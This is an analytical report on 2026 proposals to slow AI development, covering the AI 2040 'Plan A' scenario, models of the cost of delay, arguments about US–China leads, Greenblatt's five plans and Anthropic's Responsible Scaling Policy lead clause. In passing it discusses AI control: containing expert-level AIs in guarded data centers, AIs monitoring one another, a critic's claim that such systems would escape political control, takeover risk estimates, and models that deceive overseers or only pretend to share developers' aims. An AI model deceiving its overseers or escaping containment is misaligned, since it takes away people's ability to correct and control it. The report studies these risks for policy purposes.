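In July 2026 AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that proposes a joint slowdown in detail. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists the scenario's six authors, including Kokotajlo, Larsen, Greenblatt and Lifland. The roadmap for a single company and Lifland's call for many years of slowdown therefore come from the same group, so their agreement with Plan A is not independent support for it. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also contributed.

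In the scenario, the US and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through customer records and the size and power use of data centers. The two governments then move nearly all of these chips into licensed data centers. Each side's auditors can inspect the centers in the other country. The authors estimate that the governments could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and later equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. Each country would still regulate its own companies.

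In the scenario, the two governments agree to set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together from the early 2030s. Existing companies keep training and selling models below it. The governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, at about the level of top human experts. Vast numbers of AI systems at that level then work on alignment until superintelligence arrives around 2040.

The plan doesn't depend on these expert systems being trustworthy. Developers would keep them in guarded data centers with connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, while AIs from other companies and countries monitored them. The reason for the long stop is that these measures would not contain a superintelligence. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the governments could extend the stop.

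Plan A moves both the own date and the rival date from 2030 to 2040, whichever country is considered the rival. It also tries to bring the ready date forward relative to capabilities, by applying AI labor to alignment and requiring developers to publish nearly all their research methods. Publication solves the problem of secret safety evidence, but it removes any lead that depends on secret methods. Plan A favors this because it aims to prevent any one company or country from controlling the most powerful systems. To give hidden projects less to copy, governments would hold back algorithmic progress and let capabilities rise mainly through additional compute, which inspectors can count.

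The hidden 1.5 percent of chips is one reason the stop can't last forever. Astral Codex Ten reports the Plan A team's calculation that a secret project using such chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post, who appears to belong to that team, estimates that the project would have about a thirtieth of the compute the leading labs had before the deal, and about a 10 percent chance of reaching top-expert level undetected by 2040.

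This is much slower than past trends would suggest. With an eight-month halving time, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would match the labs' pre-deal level in 39 months. With a six-month halving time, it would take 29. For it to take ten years, the halving time would have to be about two years. The estimate is for a more capable system than the labs had before the deal, so algorithmic progress wouldn't have to slow quite so much, but it would still have to slow a lot.

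The same commenter sees about a 50 percent chance that the deal would end or become much weaker by then. As precedents, Alexander mentions the main nuclear arms treaties between the US and Russia, which lasted for decades before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which held for barely two years. If the AI deal collapsed, the world might have 10 or 100 times as much AI compute as when it began, and the race would go faster than before. Kokotajlo therefore wants both sides to be able to destroy the data centers built since the agreement.

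In a hypothetical case, developers are 12 months from the threshold when a deal freezes capabilities. The deal collapses after five years, and by then developers have ten times the compute, so they cross the threshold in three months. The deal has delayed the crossing by 51 months but shortened the final stretch by nine. If safety research is most productive in that stretch, as Larsen and colleagues expected in 2022, some of those 51 months are less useful for safety research than they seem.

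Kokotajlo and his colleagues give something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. Even if it did happen, he told Rodriguez and Cox, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15 percent. That estimate is hard to reconcile with a 50 percent chance that the deal fails or weakens, unless it assumes that the deal holds. If it also covers failed or weakened deals, fewer than a third of them could lead to catastrophe, yet Kokotajlo thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn against people.

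### What critics of Plan A dispute

Many critics reject the premise that superintelligence could arrive soon. According to Mowshowitz, Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks the central disagreement is about how capable future AI will be, and prefers work on defenses that would be useful either way. If superintelligence is not coming before 2050, Plan A imposes large burdens to delay something that was not imminent. Mowshowitz agrees that people who expect superintelligence to take that long should oppose the plan.

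The technologist Ramez Naam objects that the controls would be authoritarian. Mowshowitz replies that governments already restrict research, trade and speech in many ways without becoming dictatorships. That is a fair answer to the strongest version of the charge, but it doesn't remove the danger. Carlsmith, who supports serious work on restraint, also worries that international controls could concentrate power. He thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret algorithmic research everywhere would be much more frightening than data center inspections.

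From the opposite side, a commenter on Mowshowitz's post argues that a million AI systems as clever as John von Neumann would escape political control whatever the rules. In this report's terms, the critic puts the danger threshold below the long stop, so the first crossing would come in the mid-2030s instead of 2040. The authors' main answer is guarded data centers, but nobody can test in advance whether these would contain such systems. That is a good reason to set the first stop lower if the agreement allows it.

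Another dispute is over whether AI research should be published openly. In the discussion of the announcement by AI Futures Project, one participant argues that open research will let somebody discover a method so efficient that superintelligence runs on modest hardware. The same participant wants security clearances for advanced AI researchers and penalties for spreading their results. One of the authors replies that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks and safety claims. A third participant points out that if only the US and Chinese governments had the efficient method, each could run it without the other knowing. Secrecy could delay smaller groups, but it would not prevent the US or China from cheating on their agreement.

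One contributor to the scenario would rather severely restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly, and thinks this could buy 15 to 30 years in many cases. The authors also take seriously a full shutdown, which they call Plan S. They prefer Plan A because they expect any agreement to weaken with time, so it needs to produce results and benefits for the public while it lasts.

Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, calls it selectively optimistic and finds it hard to tell which parts are recommendations and which are forecasts. The scenario assumes that American leaders make wise choices, while everyone else is meant to behave realistically. It can therefore show how a slowdown might work if governments wanted one, but it offers little evidence that they will want one.

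### What delay costs

Even a perfectly enforced slowdown delays the benefits of safe superintelligence. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis in which Bostrom considers only people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen their lives, every year of delay means the deaths of some who could have lived much longer. Bostrom concludes that from their point of view the best delay is generally short, at most perhaps a few years once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. This can hold even if the initial risk is as high as 99 percent, because the best delay depends on how fast waiting reduces that risk.

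Let R be the risk of catastrophe if developers build superintelligence now, b the yearly risk of dying from something else, and d the amount by which another year of safety work reduces R. Someone who waits has to survive the year and then the arrival of superintelligence. For small yearly risks, waiting is worthwhile if

**d > b × (1 − R), approximately**

This assumes that safe superintelligence removes the other risks entirely. Bostrom sets b, the yearly risk of death from those other causes, at 2.5 percent, reasoning that people have an average of 40 years left. Carlsmith thinks this is significantly too high and uses 0.75 percent, because about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. For civilization as a whole, he uses a yearly risk of 0.1 percent from existential catastrophes other than AI, such as engineered pandemics. He concludes that waiting another year is worthwhile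 if it reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on whose survival one counts.

The choice greatly affects how long the delay should last. Suppose the risk from AI is 20 percent now and each further year of safety work removes a quarter of the remaining risk. The risk falls to 15 percent after one year, 11.3 percent after two and 8.4 percent after three, so each year reduces it by less than the one before.

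| Background risk used | Yearly rate | Best length of delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death of a present person (Bostrom) | 2.5% | 3 years |
| Death of a present person (Carlsmith) | 0.75% | 7 years |
| Existential catastrophe (Carlsmith) | 0.1% | 14 years |

If safety work stopped during the pause, d would be zero and it would be best not to delay. The calculation also counts against requiring proof of safety before anyone proceeds, because the last small reductions in risk may take many years. Carlsmith thinks these models favor at least a few years of delay, and potentially considerably more, especially for people who give weight to future generations. Leaving those generations out seems to him a glaring moral omission.

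Background risk might change during a pause. Less advanced AI could raise it by making biological weapons easier to build. It could also lower it by curing diseases, which Plan A presents as a hope for the slowdown. A pause at the level of top human experts could therefore last longer, for the same total risk, than a pause at a level with few medical benefits.

### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

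In their 2026 statements, people in the industry asked for several different things. By supporting the employees' open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", Anthropic backed building tools for setting the pace of AI development, which don't delay anything until somebody uses them. Carlsmith calls this work "building the brakes", and a government can support it without having decided to slow down.

Amodei went further in September, when he called for slower capability progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.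 He also wanted to keep advanced chips from China and stop its companies from copying American models.

The evaluators would make promises easier to check but would not slow anyone by themselves. Limits agreed among democratic countries would slow American companies together, but from the US government's perspective they would slow only its own side. The measures against China would slow a rival, and the third step, if it led to limits, would delay everyone. The plan combines slowing rivals with slowing oneself, and Amodei wants to use the time gained to advance alignment.

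He thought that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. But he estimated that the US lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so an American slowdown could add at most about a year if China kept its pace. The second year would have to come from China's dependence on American models, tighter controls, or an agreement with China.

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.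 Withholding them, like the delayed releases earlier in the year, would leave a company's own date almost unchanged.

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins." This argument concerns who leads, and it would justify refusing only if winning were safe or the rival would go ahead regardless. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. That reading is partly right because the plan includes chip restrictions, and Chinese officials would find it hard to distinguish a general slowdown from one aimed at China.

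In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should set its own pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might prefer limits that keep competitors behind it. In November Amodei proposed principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's delay in training its next model. A law could bind every American developer, including those that would never volunteer, but the agreement with China would still have to be made.

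## Arguments about leads

A developer that is ahead loses less by slowing down alone. This is why many people who worry about AI risk want careful developers to be as far ahead as possible. But a lead adds time only if the developer chooses to slow down before crossing the danger threshold.

A lead gives a developer the option to wait, and the value of that option for safety depends on how likely the developer is to use it. For example, a developer that is eight months ahead and equally likely to wait the full eight months or not at all adds four months on average, while one that is six months ahead and certain to wait the full six months adds six.

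### How large the leads are

Most public estimates compare American models with Chinese ones. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, cites Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates each model by its public release. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs seem to rush to release theirs, so the article adds two months to the US lead.

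The Institute for Progress, a think tank, based its estimate on compute instead. According to ChinaTalk, it estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It also estimates that Chinese labs close about half of that lead through distillation, which leaves 6.5 months, close to Epoch's figure. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because evidence on distillation is scarce and the 13-month figure depends on how one converts compute into time. The earlier formula for a chip shortage gives 24 months for a 16-fold gap if the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls fourfold a year, and 16 months if the rival's chip supply also doubles every year.

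Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually within a few months of each other. He knows about Anthropic's unreleased work but has to guess about OpenAI's and Google's.

None of these figures measures the lead toward the danger threshold. Epoch's is an average over general capabilities, while the danger may come from a particular one, such as automating AI research. In ChinaTalk's view, China is closest to the US in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software with little supervision. AI research consists mostly of software work, so the lead toward the threshold could be shorter than seven months.

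The estimates also show how long ago American developers had models as good as today's best Chinese ones, not how long Chinese developers will need to match today's best American ones. Suppose AI labor had doubled the pace of American progress over the past seven months. A rival working at the old pace would need 14 months to make the same progress, or three and a half months if it obtained AI systems that quadrupled its pace.

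### Racing now to slow down later

If a lead gives its holder the option to slow down, getting a bigger lead first can seem sensible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes a trip to Washington on which several people argued that the US should get further ahead of China so that it would feel more comfortable slowing down. They wanted to hinder China through export controls and measures against distillation, but Qian notes that the US can also widen the gap by advancing its own AI. Applied to companies, the argument is that careful developers should race ahead now so that they can slow down later, when the systems are more dangerous.

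The argument has four premises:

- The careful developer gets ahead and stays there.
- Racing speeds up its rivals much less than it speeds up the developer itself.
- The developer does slow down when the time comes.
- Time just before the danger threshold is worth more to safety than time now.

In the first worked example, the developer could cross in month 12 and its rival in month 18. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the developer races and could cross in month 8. The rival copies some of its results and invests more in response, which moves the rival's date to month 16. The lead grows from six months to eight, giving the developer two more months to study very powerful models. But if the developer then waits as long as it can, the first crossing comes in month 16, two months earlier than it could have come without racing.

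Whether this is a good trade depends on how much late months are worth, meaning those after the developer could have crossed. Suppose each late month is worth v early months of safety research. Without racing, the developer gets 12 early months and six late ones, worth 12 + 6v in total. With racing, it gets eight of each, worth 8 + 8v. Racing is therefore better only if v is greater than 2.

More generally, if racing brings the own date forward by a months and the rival date forward by b months, the developer loses a early months and gains a − b late ones. Racing pays if

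**v > a / (a − b)**

With a = 4, the result depends heavily on how much the rival speeds up:

| Rival date moves forward by | Lead after racing | Latest first crossing | Racing pays if a late month is worth more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 months | 10 months | Month 18 | 1 early month |
| 1 month | 9 months | Month 17 | 1.3 early months |
| 2 months | 8 months | Month 16 | 2 early months |
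| 3 months | 7 months | Month 15 | 4 early months |
| 4 months | 6 months | Month 14 | Racing never pays |

In the last row, the developer gains nothing from racing, because it is no further ahead than before and has four fewer months in total.

This calculation counts only research. A law that takes 17 months to pass would be in force before a first crossing in month 18 but not before one in month 16.

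### How much racing speeds up rivals

In his November essay, Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field" and writes that Anthropic has tried for six years to navigate this tension. He wants to lead because of what he calls the Race to the Top, in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and gets competitors to copy them. He says explicitly that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. One mechanism is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies usually become more interested in the practice.

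If this works, it could bring safety methods into use at rival companies, an effect the numbers above don't include. But Amodei adds in a footnote that the Race to the Top also works to some extent for a company that is not in front. Mowshowitz (2026) responds to this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic's progress pushes others to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices, and that this is a bad deal because even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. Some safety researchers agree with him about the effect on the industry. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several have broken with Anthropic in recent months, some of them arguing that it has pushed the wider industry closer to recursive self-improvement.

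For Chinese labs, c in the earlier copying formula can be roughly estimated. If they recover half of a 13-month lead by distillation, c is about 0.5, and a four-month American sprint would bring the Chinese date forward by two months, as in the example. ChinaTalk suggests that the true share is higher because distillation is only one way of following a leader. A lab that waits a few months can also buy the same training data and RL environments far more cheaply and skip experiments whose results are already known.

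The share may be falling, though. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, and OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. ChinaTalk points out that a model working as a coding agent still reveals the code it writes and the actions it takes, which Chinese labs can train on. If the safeguards work despite this, racing would speed up Chinese developers less than before. The safeguards would not stop an American competitor from responding to Anthropic's progress by raising more money.

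### Early time and late time

Greenblatt and Larsen favor stopping late because of help from AI labor and access to more capable systems, which are also reasons to value late time more. Larsen and colleagues guess that late time is worth five to ten times as much as a 2022 research year, which would be far above the break-even point of 2.

How far AI labor alone could raise v depends on the share of safety work that is serial. In the earlier table, tenfold labor makes a late month worth about three early ones if a quarter of the work is serial, but only 1.8 if half of it is. Even unlimited labor would raise v only to 2 in the second case, so racing could not produce a net gain in the example unless late time had some other advantage. Access to the dangerous systems may be that advantage. That access could even make some serial steps unnecessary, if researchers find that a problem they expected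 doesn't occur.

The value of late time is also the main objection to slowing down early. A developer with a six-month lead that waits four months now will have only two months of lead left when it could cross the threshold. The first crossing comes in month 18 either way, but the developer gets 16 early months and two late ones instead of 12 and six. If a late month is worth three early ones, slowing early yields the equivalent of 22 early months of research, compared with 30 for saving the whole lead.

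This is a better argument for saving a lead than for racing to enlarge it. Someone who thinks late time is especially valuable can keep the present pace and slow down near the end. Racing adds to the late months only if it widens the lead, and in the example it raises the total from 30 to 32.

A developer that saves its lead may lose it if a competitor has a breakthrough or thieves copy its model. The developer may also misjudge where the threshold is and cross it before using any of the lead. If a late month is worth three early ones, saving is worthwhile only if the developer has a better than one-in-three chance of both keeping the lead and using it.

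If AI doubles the speed of capability work at both companies, a four-month lead saved for later shrinks to two months. If safety research also doubles in speed, the developer can do as much of it in those two months as it could have done in four months earlier, so it gains nothing by waiting. Under these conditions, saving the lead helps only if AI labor speeds up safety work more than capability work, or if researchers can learn something from the powerful systems they couldn't have learned earlier.

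Some early slowing is therefore defensible even for someone who puts a high value on time gained later, especially when the rival depends on the leader's results or the developer uses the delay to do something it will need to do anyway. Anthropic's six-week delay partly fits the second case. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is setting up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, which makes it harder for a thief to erase Anthropic's lead just when the company wants to use it.

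### Would the leader slow down?

Racing looks much worse if the developer might not slow down afterward. In the example with v = 3, a developer that never waits gets eight months of safety research if it races and 12 if it doesn't. If the chance of waiting is the same in both cases, racing is the better choice only when that chance is above two-thirds.

A bigger lead might raise the chance that a developer uses it, which is probably the best argument for racing. If a developer with a six-month lead has an even chance of using it, its research is worth 21 early months on average. With an eight-month lead, a 55 percent chance would be enough to do slightly better. But racing could also lower the chance, because a company that has raised money and hired people on the promise of faster progress may find it harder to stop.

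The people Qian spoke to in Washington could not say how large a lead would be enough. Qian concludes from the policies on offer that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", and warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the pace of AI. Much of the fear about China has little to do with measured leads, and a government that treats every Chinese strength as a reason to wait will always find another. For example, people point out that China generates about twice as much electricity as the US. Qian replies that China is short of advanced chips and memory, which cheap power doesn't replace.

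Anyone who wants a lead for the sake of safety can say in advance how large a lead would be enough to slow down. If the number were 12 months, others could check whether the US was that far ahead. Advocates who decline to name a number are asking for a lead without asking for a slowdown.

Amodei's position has moved toward using the lead. In an earlier ChinaTalk interview, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if the US slowed down "absolutely correct". In his first essay on pacing, which Qian quotes, he still treated the lead over China as the limit on any slowdown among democracies. By November, as Mowshowitz summarizes him, he thought the US was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Estimates of the lead have not grown much in the meantime, so the change seems to come from his view of the danger. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes leaders will slow down as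 risks become clearer, but it also suggests that the size of the lead had not been stopping them.

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after it announced its delay, although people often expect investors to punish a company that slows. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Tech Trenches mentions that a major index was adding the stock at the close that day, which forces some funds to buy, so nobody can say how much of the rise came from the announcement. A six-week delay to a model not yet on sale is also only a mild test of investors' patience.

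### Greenblatt's five plans

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Ryan Greenblatt, October 2025) describes five plans, each for a future with less political will to act on AI risk than the one before. The single-company roadmap and AI 2040 use the same letters.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time available for safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
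| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with limited compute | Little |
| E | Almost nobody | Practically none |

Under Plan C, the company uses its months of lead to work on misalignment, then makes a quick and possibly makeshift handoff to AI systems. Under Plan D, the team tries to get as much safety research as it can from AI systems and to prepare for a handoff that is at least plausibly safe. Plan E has so little effort behind it that the main task is to create more political will.

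Greenblatt puts the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E, with the other plans in between. These are one person's judgments, and no data set could confirm them. Even Kokotajlo, who wrote AI 2040 with him, disagrees. He gave a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe under something like Plan A, though total catastrophe is not quite the same as takeover.

Time explains only part of the gap between 7 and 75 percent. A world that follows Plan A also has governments that inspect data centers, companies that spend heavily on safety, and a slower rise in capabilities. Giving a Plan E company a ten-year lead would not lower the risk to Plan A's level, because the company would make little use of it.

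The measured leads fit Plan C better than Plan B. The gap of a few months between American companies and the average gap of seven months between US and Chinese models are both within Plan C's range. To reach Plan B's one to three years, the US government would have to do more than get its own companies to cooperate. Keeping China from following American work might be just enough, since ChinaTalk estimates that China would then be 13 to 14 months behind. Tighter chip controls could extend the lead further.

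Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, which gives the staff and leaders of AI companies an important role. This conclusion follows if stronger political will is unlikely or hard to create. For someone who thinks governments could still be persuaded, the same figures are a reason to work toward Plans A and B, where the risk is lower.

### The lead clause in Anthropic's policy

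Anthropic has made its lead an explicit condition for pausing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older versions matched capability levels with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic committed to pause if it fell short. That commitment did not depend on what competitors did.

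Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, includes a commitment to delay that depends on Anthropic's lead over competitors. An appendix lists three cases. The first applies if Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model." Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" to meet that requirement, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead."

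In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good. In the third case, a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

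These cases do not cover a close race with a careless competitor, which may be the most dangerous situation. Anthropic would then lack a significant lead, and its competitors would not all have strong safety measures, so it has made no promise to delay. Tech Trenches made a similar objection to an Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, calling it a pledge "that never has to be kept, because one of them never will."

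Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters for society. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the responsible one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

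The reasoning is partly sound. A company that pauses alone stops delaying the first crossing once an independent rival overtakes it, so a promise to pause for as long as safety requires could commit Anthropic to waiting long after the pause had stopped adding time. But the clause can release Anthropic while a pause would still add time. A three-month lead may not count as "significant", which the policy does not define, but using that lead to pause would still add three months. A pause would also delay any rivals that copy Anthropic.

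The trigger is also hard to reach. In version 3.0, a model counts as highly capable if it could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. For AI research, it must be able to compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. By the time a model can do this, faster AI research at every company may have shrunk Anthropic's lead. Competitors also keep their best models in-house, so Anthropic would have trouble getting clear evidence that none of them is close. According to the policy, the company will often lack the information to tell whether a case applies.

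A separate provision adds scrutiny to arguments about rivals. Anthropic must publish regular reports on the risks of its models. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly because others pose the same risk anyway, it must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs. When that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the report. Outsiders could learn from the report how large Anthropic believes its lead is, unless the company redacts that part.

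Many critics thought Anthropic had broken its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic had scaled back its safety commitments because of competitive pressure oversimplified but not wrong. He describes outsiders who now consider such commitments worthless and expect Anthropic to do nothing that would interfere much with its business plans. He also asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

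Anthropic revised the policy several times in the following months. In April, with version 3.1, it stated explicitly that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which it said had been true all along. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July, keeps the February wording of the lead clause. The appendix now adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even outside the three cases.

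The July version also changed what counts as highly capable. A model now qualifies if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic clarified that a model has not crossed this threshold if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall rate of progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic reasons that the trend would then probably continue instead of accelerating. But a company could be relying on AI for most of its research without having triggered the lead clause.

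The pretraining delay Anthropic announced in November seems to have gone further than the clause required. Amodei described American companies as only a few months apart, which is hard to reconcile with clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. So the company has shown that it will sometimes slow down without a large lead. But a pause Anthropic decides on as it goes along encourages others less than one it has promised in advance, because a competitor or government considering its own slowdown can't count on it.

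## Arguments about using AI labor

A lead of a few months would allow more safety work if AI systems did most of it. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap depends on this, and "using AI labor to buy time" is now a common description of it. The phrase can refer to AI systems that study why models deceive people or to ones that design missile defenses. These jobs affect different dates, and some affect no date until a government or a developer makes a further decision.

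### Which date each job moves

Greenblatt and Larsen consider safety research the most important use of AI labor, and list "buying lead time" as a separate use. The main jobs under both headings can be sorted by date:

| Job for AI labor | Date it moves | What else has to happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools for verifying an agreement | Own and rival dates together | Governments agree to slow down |
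| Demonstrations of risks and capabilities | Own and rival dates together | People with power are persuaded and act |
| Military research and faster industry | Rival date | A government uses its strength to hold rivals back |
| Safety research | Ready date | Developers use the results |

AI systems could help with verification by designing better monitoring hardware for chips and searching for secret projects. They could also inspect another country's data center and report only whether it complied with the agreement. That would ease one problem with green-lighting, which is that human inspectors from a rival state would learn the algorithms they were checking.

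A demonstration might show that a model deceives its overseers, or that it can carry out an attack nobody thought possible. A demonstration that persuades only the company that produced it delays only that company.

The military work includes missiles and drones for attacking data centers, as well as defenses against ballistic missiles. Holding a rival back raises y in the formula for the gain in margin, but this adds no time unless the leader slows down too. A government strong enough to enforce a halt on everyone, including its own companies, could delay both dates.

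Choosing between these jobs means comparing a fairly direct gain with a chance of a larger one. Suppose the same AI labor could either bring the ready date forward by three months or build verification tools that make a 12-month joint slowdown more likely. The tools are the better choice if they raise the chance of the slowdown by more than 25 percentage points. For a ten-year slowdown, the threshold is 2.5 points. Both figures assume that safety work continues at full speed and that all the added months are useful. Timing is a further difficulty. Greenblatt and Larsen warn that AI systems may not be very useful for military work, cyber operations or surveillance until they are much more capable than the first systems that transform AI research.

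Every job in the table also uses compute that could have gone to capabilities. In an earlier example, cutting capability compute by a fifth moved a developer's own crossing date from month 12 to month 15. If the developer spent that fifth on demonstrations that persuaded nobody, it would still delay the first crossing by three months, provided its rival was at least three months behind. Switching the chips off would cause the same delay, so the delay is not evidence that the AI labor was useful. If the chips came from customer services instead of research, most of the delay would disappear.

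Some preparation for safety work could also make dangerous AI arrive sooner. Greenblatt and Larsen want AI systems to get better at conceptual reasoning that is hard to check, and suggest training them to rediscover results in fields such as physics and economics. They acknowledge that this is capability research and could speed up AI progress. As with RLHF, its value depends on whether it brings the ready date forward by more than it does the first crossing.

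### Two feedback loops

In a 2025 essay, Carlsmith describes safety and capabilities as two competing feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems speed up the work of building better ones. In the safety loop, developers use sufficiently safe AI systems to improve society's ability to handle the next, more capable ones. That ability includes making AI systems safer, judging how dangerous they are, and holding back development when necessary. Developers can then safely use the more capable systems to improve that ability further.

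The safety loop can succeed by outpacing the capability loop, which requires AI labor to bring the ready date forward faster than the first crossing is brought forward. It can also succeed by restraining the capability loop, which requires AI labor to help delay the first crossing.

One objection is that safety research has no comparable feedback loop. Successful capability research makes the next AI system a better researcher, whereas an AI system doing safety research may be no better at it after a success. Success mainly allows developers to use a more capable system, which somebody still has to build. Carlsmith accepts part of this objection in a footnote, where he writes that if developers rely heavily on restraint, safety work also goes without more capable AI labor, and the feedback stalls.

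A stalled loop can still be very useful. In the earlier example, a six-month pause yielded two and a half years' worth of safety research. AI labor doesn't get faster during such a pause, but safety research still gains on capabilities because capabilities have stopped advancing.

Without a pause, safety may fall behind even as it speeds up. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt assumes that the speed-up of safety labor is the speed-up of capability labor raised to the power 0.6. This gives:

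| Speed-up of capability labor | Speed-up of safety labor | Capability speed-up divided by safety speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.9 times | 1.6 |
| 15 times | 5.1 times | 3.0 |
| 100 times | 16 times | 6.3 |

The last row is an extrapolation and probably overstates the speedup in safety labor, since Greenblatt expects safety to lag slightly further behind once AI speeds up capability labor more than 15 times. He thinks it will then be harder to get good safety work out of AI systems and to keep them under control. Even before that point, safety labor speeds up less because safety research is more confused than capability research and its results are harder to verify. Greenblatt and Larsen think that safety research probably gains more from extra labor, while capability research depends more on compute. If so, the gap in progress would be smaller than the gap in labor shown in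 the table.

Suppose nevertheless that only labor matters and that capabilities and safety each have 12 months of unaided work left, so the margin is zero. At the speeds in the second row, the developer crosses the danger threshold in about 24 days, while safety work takes about 2.4 months. AI labor has therefore created a shortfall of about a month and a half. A joint pause of that length would remove the shortfall, as long as the AI systems kept working on safety.

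Some critics think AI labor can't help much until people have largely solved alignment. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who say that using AI systems to align their successors has an "ordering error", because developers would have to solve alignment before they could use those systems safely. He replies that a system can be safe to use at one level of capability even if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. In a later essay, he says that if capability work gets fast, plentiful AI labor while safety work still depends on scarce human labor, that is a recipe for disaster unless little safety work is needed or developers hold back a great deal. He also disagrees with advocates who would give up on technical safety work and promote only restraint.

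AI labor may also help with restraint. Carlsmith suggests that AI systems could negotiate, find deals that benefit both sides, and help make commitments verifiable. But he worries about whether large amounts of restraint are achievable, which is one reason he puts so much weight on automating alignment research. The obstacles are largely political, and faster research does little to remove many of them. Suppose a treaty needs three months of technical drafting and 12 months for governments to ratify it. If AI labor makes drafting ten times as fast, the total falls from 15 months to 12.3. AI labor might also persuade governments to ratify sooner, but using an AI system to influence political decisions requires more trust in it than using it for drafting.

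### What AI systems have managed so far

AI systems were already doing parts of safety research in 2025. Carlsmith mentioned that they graded other models' answers during training, monitored models' written reasoning for signs of cheating, and identified experiments in which a model had only pretended to share its developers' aims. He described the complete process, from coming up with ideas to running experiments and interpreting the results, as work for future systems.

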